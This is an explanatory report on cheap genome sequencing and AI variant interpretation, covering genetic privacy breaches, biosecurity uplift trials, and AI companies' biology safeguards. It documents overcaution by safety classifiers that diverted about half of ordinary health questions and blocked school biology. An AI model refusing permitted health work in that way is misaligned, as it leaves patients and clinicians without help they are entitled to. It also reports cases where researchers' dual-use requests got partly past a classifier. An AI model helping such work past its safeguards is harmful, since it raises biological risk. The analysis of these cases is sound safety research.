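These customers had at least chosen to take a test and share information, unlike a sibling whose risk someone infers from a relative's result. AI contributes little to either the breach or this kind of inference. The inference relies on ordinary inheritance, and the scale of the breach depended on how many relatives were in the same database. Cheap sequencing increases the risk indirectly, because more families will have at least one member whose genome is on file.

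### Employers, insurers and governments

The best-documented case of misuse by an employer is more than 20 years old. The American railway company BNSF secretly tested workers' blood for a genetic variant after they reported wrist injuries, apparently hoping to show that their genes, rather than their work, had caused the injuries. In 2002 it agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle the case, which covered about three dozen workers it had tested or tried to test. Many countries have since restricted how employers and insurers can use genetic information, though the rules have gaps.

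BNSF needed a blood sample and a specialised laboratory, but a similar test would now be cheaper and easier to arrange. AI could also give an employer or insurer an interpretation without involving a geneticist who might object, but that interpretation would not necessarily be accurate. Risk scores for common diseases, for example, often reveal little about an individual. The writer with bipolar disorder had a roughly average score for another condition that they clearly had and that ran in the family. An insurer that relied on such scores could turn people away, or charge them more, for risks they do not have.

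Insurers can also study genetic data without looking up individual applicants. British newspapers have reported that insurance companies used UK Biobank's data, and the oversight committee says 31 participants withdrew after the reports. Research on half a million anonymous volunteers is different from refusing cover to one of them, but some participants evidently did not expect insurers to use their data.

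State surveillance has affected far more people. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that authorities in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65. They gathered some of it through free medical examinations, which state media said nearly 19 million people attended that year. Human Rights Watch found no sign that the authorities gave people a real choice or told them what the DNA was for.

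The Xinjiang programme did not need AI or cheap whole-genome sequencing. Police DNA databases usually record only a few dozen positions in the genome, which is enough to identify a person or a close relative. Cheaper sequencing could let a government learn much more from the samples it already holds, including people's ancestry and some disease risks, and AI would reduce the number of specialists needed to analyse millions of genomes. A government that can compel people to give samples could also afford the specialists, so for states these tools would mostly lower costs.

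### Theft from laboratories

Patients cannot protect themselves from a breach at the laboratory that tests them. Between 11 and 17 June 2026, an intruder had access to part of the network of Baylor Genetics, an American clinical laboratory. According to the company's *Security Update*, the exposed data may include patients' names, dates of birth, test results, health insurance details and, for a very small group, Social Security numbers. OODA Loop's *2.8M affected in Baylor Genetics breach involving medical data* reports that the company told the US government the breach affected about 2.8 million people. Those affected include employees as well as patients.

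Baylor Genetics says it knows of no confirmed identity theft, fraud or other misuse. No group had claimed responsibility for the breach by early September, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *2.8 million people affected by data breach at Baylor Genetics*. These facts offer little lasting reassurance, because a patient can't replace a genetic diagnosis the way they can a stolen card number, and the diagnosis will still be true in 30 years.

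Baylor receives samples and information from doctors and other laboratories, so many of the patients may never have heard of it. Baylor's notice does not mention AI, which would have added little to the value of the test results because specialists had already interpreted them. AI matters more when thieves take raw genomes. A criminal without training in genetics used to have little use for a raw variant file, but an AI agent can now pick out the variants that might embarrass the person sequenced or interest a buyer.

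Reanalysis is one of the main benefits for patients, but it works only if laboratories keep genomes for years, and thieves could steal a large store of genomes all at once. Laboratories have more reason to keep genomes as the tools improve.

### The case for personal access

People who favour personal access argue that a genome belongs to the person it came from, who should be free to read it without a doctor's permission. They can also point to people the medical system does not serve. Tandy-Connor and colleagues, despite their warnings, acknowledge that consumer tests reach people who have no family history of disease, cannot get a clinical test or cannot afford one. The writer with bipolar disorder found a plausible explanation, which no doctor had offered, for years of strong reactions to medicines. Another enthusiast, in an online discussion of home sequencing, said the preventive medical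 advice that coding agents had drawn from their genome was the most useful they had ever received.

Home sequencing can also protect privacy, because people who sequence and analyse a genome themselves do not have to send it to a company that could lose or sell it. One reader of the Tom's Hardware report suggested that this might justify paying about $5,000 for something a company sells for a few hundred. The leaks of data on Baylor's patients and UK Biobank's volunteers support this argument, since both came from professional institutions. Restricting what people may do with their own genomes would not have prevented either leak.

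Analyzing a genome at home can still compromise privacy. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, so any part of the genome that a user enters leaves the computer, even if the full file stays there. To avoid this, the user needs a model and a toolkit that run entirely on their own machine. Even then, the genome contains information about parents, siblings and children, who have not agreed to the analysis and may not want to hear the results.

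The medical risk depends mainly on what people do after reading a result. A false result does little damage if a clinical laboratory checks it before the person has an operation or changes a medicine. Horton and colleagues similarly advise doctors to be confident of where a result came from and how it was interpreted before basing any decision on it. But many people have difficulty getting a laboratory check. Those who turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford a clinical test may not be able to afford a confirmatory one either.

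## Does cheaper genome reading make biological weapons easier to build?

Cheaper reading of human genomes does very little to make biological weapons easier to build. Two related technologies are more concerning: models that can design genetic sequences as well as judge them, and AI agents that can run biological software for untrained people. In one trial, AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems at a computer. The largest laboratory trial found no significant rise in the number of novices who finished the work, but it used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

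### The steps between a genome and a weapon

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the path to a biological attack as a series of steps. An attacker forms a harmful intention, develops an idea and turns it into biological data, such as the genome of a pathogen. They then make a living organism from the data, grow it, test it and release it. The attacker has to complete every step, so a new technology adds to the danger mainly if it makes one of the hard steps easier.

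A patient's genome sequence contains no instructions for making a pathogen. The same machines can read viruses, but price was never much of an obstacle to doing that. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as a human genome, so reading one was already cheap when a human genome cost thousands of dollars to sequence. Researchers have also shared pathogen genomes in public databases for decades.

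Interpreting the patient's variants gives an attacker little more help. AlphaMissense's scores for human proteins, for example, contain no information about how to build a virus. The term "pathogenic variant" can mislead, because it has nothing to do with pathogens. Peppin and colleagues list "pathogenic variant prediction" as a biological tool alongside protein design, but the threat they examine is the design of toxins and microbes.

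The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI systems, focuses its 2026 brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* on tools that materially help with biological design, engineering, optimisation or the planning of experiments. The Forum says many defensive or analytic tools, including those for "benign classification, interpretation, or quality control", are not its primary focus. It does not call these tools safe or list which ones it means, but a program that ranks a sick child's variants fits the description well.

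Some developers of genomic models take a similar view of their own work. *GENEB* (2026) introduced a benchmark that compares 40 genomic models on 100 prediction tasks, most of them about humans and other well-studied organisms. Its developers acknowledge that people could in principle use such models to design pathogens, but they believe that measuring how well the models predict does not meaningfully change that risk. They are judging their own project, but the reasoning is sound. Ranking existing models gives nobody a new ability, though it might help someone choose one.

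Some people also fear that someone could use a population's genetic data to aim a weapon at one ethnic group. The British Medical Association concluded in 1999 that such weapons were not yet practical, but that it would be complacent to assume they never could be.

### Models that both predict and design

The case for concern is strongest when the same model can both interpret variants and write DNA. Evo 2 scores human variants using the probabilities it assigns to DNA letters, and it can use the same probabilities to extend a sequence by repeatedly adding a likely next letter. A developer who releases the model's weights so that hospitals can score variants therefore also releases the ability to generate sequences. The Frontier Model Forum describes Evo 2 as a model that can predict the effects of genetic variation and support design "at genome scale".

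*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) cites a September 2025 paper in which researchers used genomic language models to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Geneticists use the same class of model to score variants. The work does not show that anyone could design a human virus this way.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, explains that Evo 2's developers tried to limit this risk by leaving viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. The Forum warns that others may be able to restore some of what developers remove this way. The exclusion is useful, but it can't be the only protection for a model that anyone can download.

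The other part of the argument is about skill. Learning to align sequencing reads, list variants, search databases and run a predictor on human data also teaches methods that work on bacteria and viruses. Public health laboratories use many of them every day. An AI agent that can carry out these steps for a geneticist could probably do the same for someone studying another organism, with different reference data and some different programs. A biology toolkit built for hospitals could therefore make its users somewhat more capable in general, whatever their intentions.

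The connection between cheaper genome reading and biological weapons is real but weak. Analysing a virus's genome describes a virus that already exists, and someone with that skill would still have to design something new, make it and test it. Skills used in genome analysis can carry over to work on pathogens, but so can those taught in programming courses, statistics textbooks and genetics degrees. If transferable skills were enough to make a tool a weapons risk, most of bioinformatics would be a weapons risk too.

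According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, developers and policymakers have not agreed on which capabilities of biological models create the greatest risk. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose starting with those that could help someone create a disease that could cause a pandemic. They argue that toxins and diseases that do not spread can kill many people, but that the harm is self-limiting. They want evaluations to be narrowly targeted. Under that approach, Evo 2's ability to generate sequences would deserve testing before release, while a program that only ranks human variants would be a very low priority.

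### Lower barriers and greater harm

The Frontier Model Forum divides the risks from combining AI agents with biological tools into two categories. The first is lower barriers to entry. Many biological tools are hard to use because a person has to know which one suits the task, prepare the input, write code to connect several programs and interpret the output. An AI agent can help with all of these steps, so it could increase risk without advancing the science, by letting less experienced people use existing tools.

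The second category is a higher ceiling of harm. The worry is that experts, perhaps working for a state, could use AI to develop threats that would otherwise be beyond them. The Forum mentions better design, faster optimisation and the coordination of several tools in one project as ways AI could help.

Variant interpretation relates to the first category, but only indirectly. The obstacles the Forum lists also kept patients and many doctors from analysing genomes themselves. When the max.pm reviewer used Claude Code to check variants against raw sequencing data, an AI agent removed this kind of barrier for a harmless purpose. The agent's general ability to run software is what carries over to riskier work, and the agent would have that ability even if nobody had built a toolkit for clinical genetics.

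It is harder to see how variant interpretation would help experts build more dangerous weapons. Designers need predictors to choose among the many sequences a model may propose, but a predictor helps only if it covers the organism and property they care about. A model that predicts which human variants cause disease does not predict whether a microbe will survive or spread. Predictors trained on pathogens would be more concerning, but hospitals do not need them to diagnose genetic diseases.

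The Forum drew its categories from conversations with experts and calls its findings preliminary. The categories help sort the possible risks but do not measure them.

### What the trials measured

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available sources would give. Researchers measure it by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet, then comparing the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based ("in silico") tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports trials of both kinds. The AI company Reflection ran a smaller written exercise for its *Beam Model Technical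 Report* (2026).

| Trial | Participants | Setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, planning trial | not stated | Written plan | Much higher scores with Claude 4 models |
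| Reflection | 20 | Written plan | No statistically significant difference |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. AI clearly helped them, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores, novices with AI also scored higher than experts who had only the internet. This comparison slightly favors the novices, since the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that many participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have.

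Hong and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025, with the companies' biological safety filters switched off. The participants worked on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

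With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The confidence interval is compatible with AI reducing the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Overall, these models seem to have given novices modest help at most, and possibly none that affected the final result.

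A later analysis makes the trial less reassuring about current models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the AI models for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding participants back. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. But better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, and how much it helps won't be known until someone repeats the trial.

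Anthropic's two results show the same gap between planning and laboratory work. In its planning trial, biodefence experts scored plans much higher when the people writing them had access to Claude than when they had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), gives ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's laboratory pilot, Claude made no visible difference, but the tasks were fairly basic and both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that laboratory inexperience may be a smaller obstacle than many people assume. The pilot can support no more than a hint because it had only eight participants doing basic tasks, and most participants in the much larger trial by Hong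 and colleagues failed to finish.

Reflection concluded that neither of the models it tested offers material uplift to novices, which is a firmer conclusion than its data allow. It acknowledged the small sample, a significant outlier and the lack of any laboratory test. Participants relied solely on their assigned model, so there was apparently no internet-only group to show what AI added. These limitations make the study weak evidence for or against uplift.

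### Can an agent run the tools by itself?

RAND's June 2026 assessment, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to biology toolkits because it tested AI agents rather than people. It gave agents running on seven leading language models two kinds of test. In the first, the agents had to name a suitable biological tool for a job. Many scored around 80% when the question only described what the tool should do. When the question placed the job within a realistic project, scores fell for every model, often to between 30% and 70%.

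The agents then tried to use two tools for predicting or redesigning proteins. They usually navigated the software and followed a sensible plan, but most failed on some attempts, often because of a single data-handling error. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help, so an expert might struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

The tests are limited as evidence about risk. RAND had already installed the tools. The agents worked only on a computer, so nobody checked whether the proteins would function. Lee and colleagues had no human group for comparison, so the results do not measure uplift. But each agent received only one request and no further help. A person correcting its mistakes might have got better results, so the tests may understate what people and agents can do together.

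Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because the most advanced commercial models often declined to answer or were blocked by a filter, especially when a question involved a virus. In RAND's tests, models that answered nearly everything also did worse on realistic questions, so refusals do not explain the whole drop. *Same Biology, Different Scores* warns that ordinary multiple-choice tests do not distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. It also found that a model can do well on biology questions and badly on versions that require it to run code.

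None of the agents interpreted a patient's variants, so RAND's results aren't direct evidence about clinical toolkits. They do support the idea that agents can take over some of the work that once required a trained user. The biosecurity researcher Stephen Turner reviews such tests and examines how far their measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk (Turner (2026), *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*). For instance, a score of 80% for choosing software can't be converted into a probability that someone will build a weapon.

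### Five cases from Anthropic

Trials that test what people could do with AI don't show what anyone is trying to do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

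| Subject | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Safety classifier blocked a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Bird flu | Weaker Claude models helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a design program, with new medicines as the stated aim |
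| Other toxins | Helped redesign them by computer and write progress reports |

None of the five cases involved clinical genomics. The closest is the bird flu case, in which the researcher had sequencing data from the virus and used Claude for data analysis. That supports the argument that analytical skills carry over between organisms, but Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and the uplift limited.

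Anthropic's safety classifier stopped only some of the requests in these cases, though news reports often described them as attempts that Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the work on venoms and toxins had gone ahead largely unimpeded. The company says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant harm. They were working scientists, and all five projects could have had medical or defensive uses. The orthopoxvirus application, for example, focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic was still suspicious for several reasons, including links to military or state programmes and efforts to hide who was using Claude. It withheld the names of the countries, institutions and techniques, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

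Some accounts of the report went further than Anthropic did. An article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, republished by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), cited the cases as evidence that people are already trying to use AI to do harm. Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, published by CNN, described all of them as potentially concerning, whereas Anthropic had written that most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential.

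The cases mainly concern the Forum's second category, greater harm from experts. These researchers already had training and institutional support, and at least some had access to specialised laboratories. A novice with a genome-analysis toolkit would have none of these. The cases do not show how common such work is, because Anthropic selected them for being notable and can see only what happens on its own services.

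### Laboratories, materials and testing

Sceptics have long argued that information is only a small part of what an attacker needs. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found no good evidence that the AI models of the time increased the risk. They pointed out that an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Their finding about AI's usefulness is now dated, because Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic later measured large gains from AI on tasks done outside the lab. Their argument about the physical steps has held up better.

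The laboratory trial supports it. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts, yet only 9 of the 153 completed the core tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials first, without attracting attention. (An attacker might also take longer than eight weeks and be more determined than a paid or volunteer participant.)

Testing is another obstacle, particularly for anything new. Lee and colleagues note that AI-designed proteins may not work, so researchers have to screen candidates in a laboratory to find the few that do. Viruses are also subject to a trade-off. Jetelina writes that they are typically either highly lethal or highly contagious, because a virus that kills its host quickly has less chance to spread. This trade-off is hard to overcome but not absolute, so it only partly reduces the risk.

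Other specialists think that sceptics rely too heavily on the difficulty of laboratory work. Much of that difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing experiments and can rarely get from written instructions. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that faith in this barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. The example shows that a determined individual can learn difficult techniques, but it is an imperfect guide to biology because chemistry does not involve keeping cells or viruses alive.

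Automation could eventually weaken the barrier. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories could reduce the practical expertise their users need. However, people built and stocked AutoDNA, fixed some of its equipment and interpreted some of its results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals. A malicious user would also need access to such a laboratory, which its operators could refuse.

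The strength of the laboratory barrier matters a great deal for design models and for chatbots that give experimental advice, but much less for variant interpretation. Even if laboratory work became easy, nobody could use a list of a patient's variants to work out what to make.

### Sequencing as a defence

Sequencing also helps defend against outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. When patients fall ill with an unknown infection, a laboratory can sequence the microbe and compare it with known ones. Repeated sequencing shows how the microbe is spreading and changing. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine developers started work from it within days.

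Faster and cheaper machines let more hospitals do this, and do it sooner. AI can speed up the analysis, and Jetelina says its benefits include deciphering a new virus and helping to develop a vaccine or treatment. Biosecurity specialists worry about skills carrying over from human genomes to pathogens, but public health laboratories need those same skills during an outbreak.

Specialists who study the threat often ask for more of this work. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government might handle a crisis involving advanced AI and biology. Its proposals include better biological surveillance and early warning. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped develop American guidance for companies that make DNA, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the ways AI can improve biosecurity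 deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

The benefit is clearest for natural outbreaks, which happen regularly. Early warning can also limit the damage from an attack, but it does not prevent one, and a sequence alone does not produce a vaccine or deliver it to patients. Anthropic acknowledges that even the research that troubled it, on how bird flu adapts to mammals, could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. They could do this only if someone was sequencing the virus.

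## How have AI companies restricted biology, and what did that cost medical users?

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a filter that handed almost every biology question to an older model, including ordinary health questions. The filter affected medical users heavily at first, diverting nearly half of the health questions in one audit. Anthropic narrowed it in August, so a doctor asking about a patient should now run into it much less often, but professional biology research still needs special permission. OpenAI has limited its specialist biology model to vetted organisations.

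### A launch with biology switched off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, to the public on 9 June 2026. HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards relaxed, only to selected biology researchers and to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects requests in restricted areas. When the classifier detects one, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August.

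Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds the classifier. Staff write rules, called a constitution, that separate allowed from restricted content. They then produce training examples based on the rules and train the classifier on them. The rules restrict both clearly harmful and dual-use content. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to the restricted content. At launch, that margin covered nearly all of biology.

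Anthropic expected the restrictions to frustrate legitimate users. Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, and it estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic also argues that a request's purpose is often unclear from its wording. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

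A simple calculation shows why a developer might choose such a wide margin. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, M the harm from answering a dangerous request, and F the cost of diverting a harmless one. Diverting is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

For small p, this means roughly p > F/M. If M is a million times F, the developer should divert any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. But M includes only the harm Fable 5 would add beyond what the fallback model makes possible, because the user still gets the fallback model's answer. F is higher for a doctor in the middle of a case than for a curious student.

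Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a good classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and divert about 500,000 harmless ones.

### What the launch filter caught

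pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery, and most people who asked it about biology got a different model.

The best measurement of the effect on patients comes from *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a study from a Boston hospital. The researchers entered 500 questions into Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and recorded whether a fallback notice appeared for each one. The questions came from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of health questions that people type into search engines.

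| Type of question | Diverted to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All questions | 243 of 500 (49%) |
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Diagnosis or treatment, in any field | 1 of 55 (2%) |

Anthropic had said that fallbacks affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's covered all sessions, including those unrelated to health.

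The classifier diverted 27 of the 30 questions that contained the word "cancer". Fable 5 answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" but not "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" It also answered a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but the same question about low blood pressure went to Opus. Adiniaev and colleagues did not rephrase and retest any questions, so they could not separate the effect of wording from that of subject matter. Still, it is hard to think of a threat that would explain the difference between the two blood-pressure questions.

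The audit did not record what Opus 4.8 said next, so it does not show that anyone went without an answer or got a worse one. In another 21 cases, Fable 5 began to answer and a safety interruption cut it off. The researchers consider this more worrying clinically because the reader gets only part of an answer and may miss the qualification that would have followed.

The team also gave the same 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95. Only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable 5 diverted, so the two companies' systems evidently restrict very different questions.

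In another test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 exam questions, or 36%. The tester took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions for AI models. The report names no author or institution and appears on a website under the handle seconds0.

The 36% figure depends on the mix of subjects. Fable 5 blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security, and 11 of the 15 on virology, where the tester expected blocks. It blocked 32 of the 45 questions (71%) on high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. The higher block rate for high-school biology than for virology, which the tester emphasizes, could be due to chance because each subject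 had only 15 questions.

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so most people whose health questions Fable 5 diverted probably still got an answer, though from a somewhat weaker model. But the exam test used Claude Code, where a block produced an error message and no fallback answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that one such error can halt a session in which several agents work together. This is a more serious problem for a geneticist than a change of model, because an agent working through a list of variants could stop halfway.

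### Disputes over the evidence of risk

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government directive and restored it on 1 July. DIGIT reports that the directive was an export control aimed at foreign nationals. While the model was unavailable, an anonymous biologist published *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay on the blog Cremieux.

The biologist argues that nearly all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a technology must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist thinks Anthropic has not done this. It publishes scores from its tests of biological risk but not the questions, the settings or the model's answers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests measure anything dangerous. The biologist also expects abilities to grow gradually, because progress in biology depends on slow experiments, so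 society could respond to dangers as they appear.

The risk tests are secret, so in the essay the biologist examines a test that outsiders can inspect, Anthropic's bioinformatics benchmark BioMysteryBench, and reports several errors. One question is about which human organ a dataset came from, but the dataset contains mouse genes. In another, a sample that is supposed to contain a certain bacterium seems to contain a fungus instead.

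Faults in a bioinformatics benchmark are weak evidence about separate tests of weapons risk, and the biologist admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. The blog post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies, and the essay relies on two of Mechanize's essays. The claim that no empirical case exists is also too strong, since Anthropic's planning trial and the novice study by Zhang and colleagues both measured large gains on computer-based tasks. Progress has not been slow either. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and its successor Fable 5.2, released within six months, scored 74.6%.

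The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, and people with the opposite worry share it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence to find that Mythos 5.1, a later model, falls short of the company's next tier of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The review also asks Anthropic to give the model more computing power during tests, which might raise its scores, or to justify the current level. Independent testing would help settle whether Anthropic overstates the danger, as the essay's author suspects, or understates it, as this review suggests it might.

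### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic released a retrained classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that overblocking had by then become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

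Fable 5 now answers many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and helps healthcare professionals more with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that some harmless requests will still fall within the safety margin.

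Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the 85% more narrowly, as the drop in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the classifier had improved equally for every question in the Boston audit, about 36 of the 500 (7%) would still be diverted. The real number could be quite different, because the improvement was probably uneven and Anthropic had added another classifier in July in response to a cybersecurity problem.

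Anthropic gives no figure for how much misuse the new classifier misses. It says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. A company can cut false positives by 85% by making a classifier better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones or by making it more lenient, and only the rate of missed misuse would show which happened. Anthropic has some reason to withhold details that would help people get past the filter, but an overall rate would reveal little.

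### Where variant interpretation falls

Anthropic does not mention variant interpretation among the tasks it has opened or those it restricts. The closest permitted tasks are interpreting laboratory results and helping healthcare professionals with clinical work. A doctor who asks whether a KCNQ2 variant explains an infant's seizures is asking for both. As for restricted tasks, Anthropic wrote in September that questions about life sciences research and development would still go to its Opus models. That seems to include questions from a scientist searching thousands of unsolved genomes for a new disease gene.

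Variant interpretation is therefore probably permitted in patient care and restricted in research, even when the analysis is identical. Reanalysis is often both care and research. The o3 Deep Research project, for example, was a study that also returned diagnoses to families. A hospital doing similar work with Fable could not be sure in advance which model would answer.

The classifier also has to infer purpose from text, and variant reports are full of gene names, protein changes and the word "pathogenic". Adiniaev and colleagues point out that clinical vocabulary overlaps heavily with the vocabulary of the restricted areas. One of the school biology questions that Fable 5 blocked was about which change to a messenger RNA would be most harmful, which is variant interpretation in its simplest form. The classifier almost certainly diverted a lot of variant interpretation at launch. It is less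 clear how much it diverts now, because neither test used real variant files and the Boston audit predates the August revision. A laboratory could check by running some solved cases through Fable and noting which model answers.

### Vetted access

Both companies offer professional biologists managed access. Anthropic's version is called the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the launch of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Members can use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has safeguards designed for professional research. That month, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad.

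The arrangement continues with Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers can now apply for the model through the programme, while the public gets the same model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic announces no further loosening of Fable's biology safeguards there. With Mythos models, Anthropic by default keeps users' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days to monitor them for misuse. It is introducing a system that would store this data on the customer's own infrastructure instead. Until a hospital has that system, any part of a genome it enters would normally remain with Anthropic for those 30 days.

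OpenAI instead built a separate model, GPT‑Rosalind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for vetted enterprise customers in the United States. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved staff. On 11 September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

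Access now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier provides an older model, under stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier, for frontier biology, requires a further review and includes a GPT-6 version that only a limited set of organisations can use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
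|---|---|---|
| What vetting unlocks | The public model with looser biology safeguards | Separate biology models in two tiers |
| Who can apply | Life-science researchers, through the verification programme | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement; US university laboratories through an academic plan |
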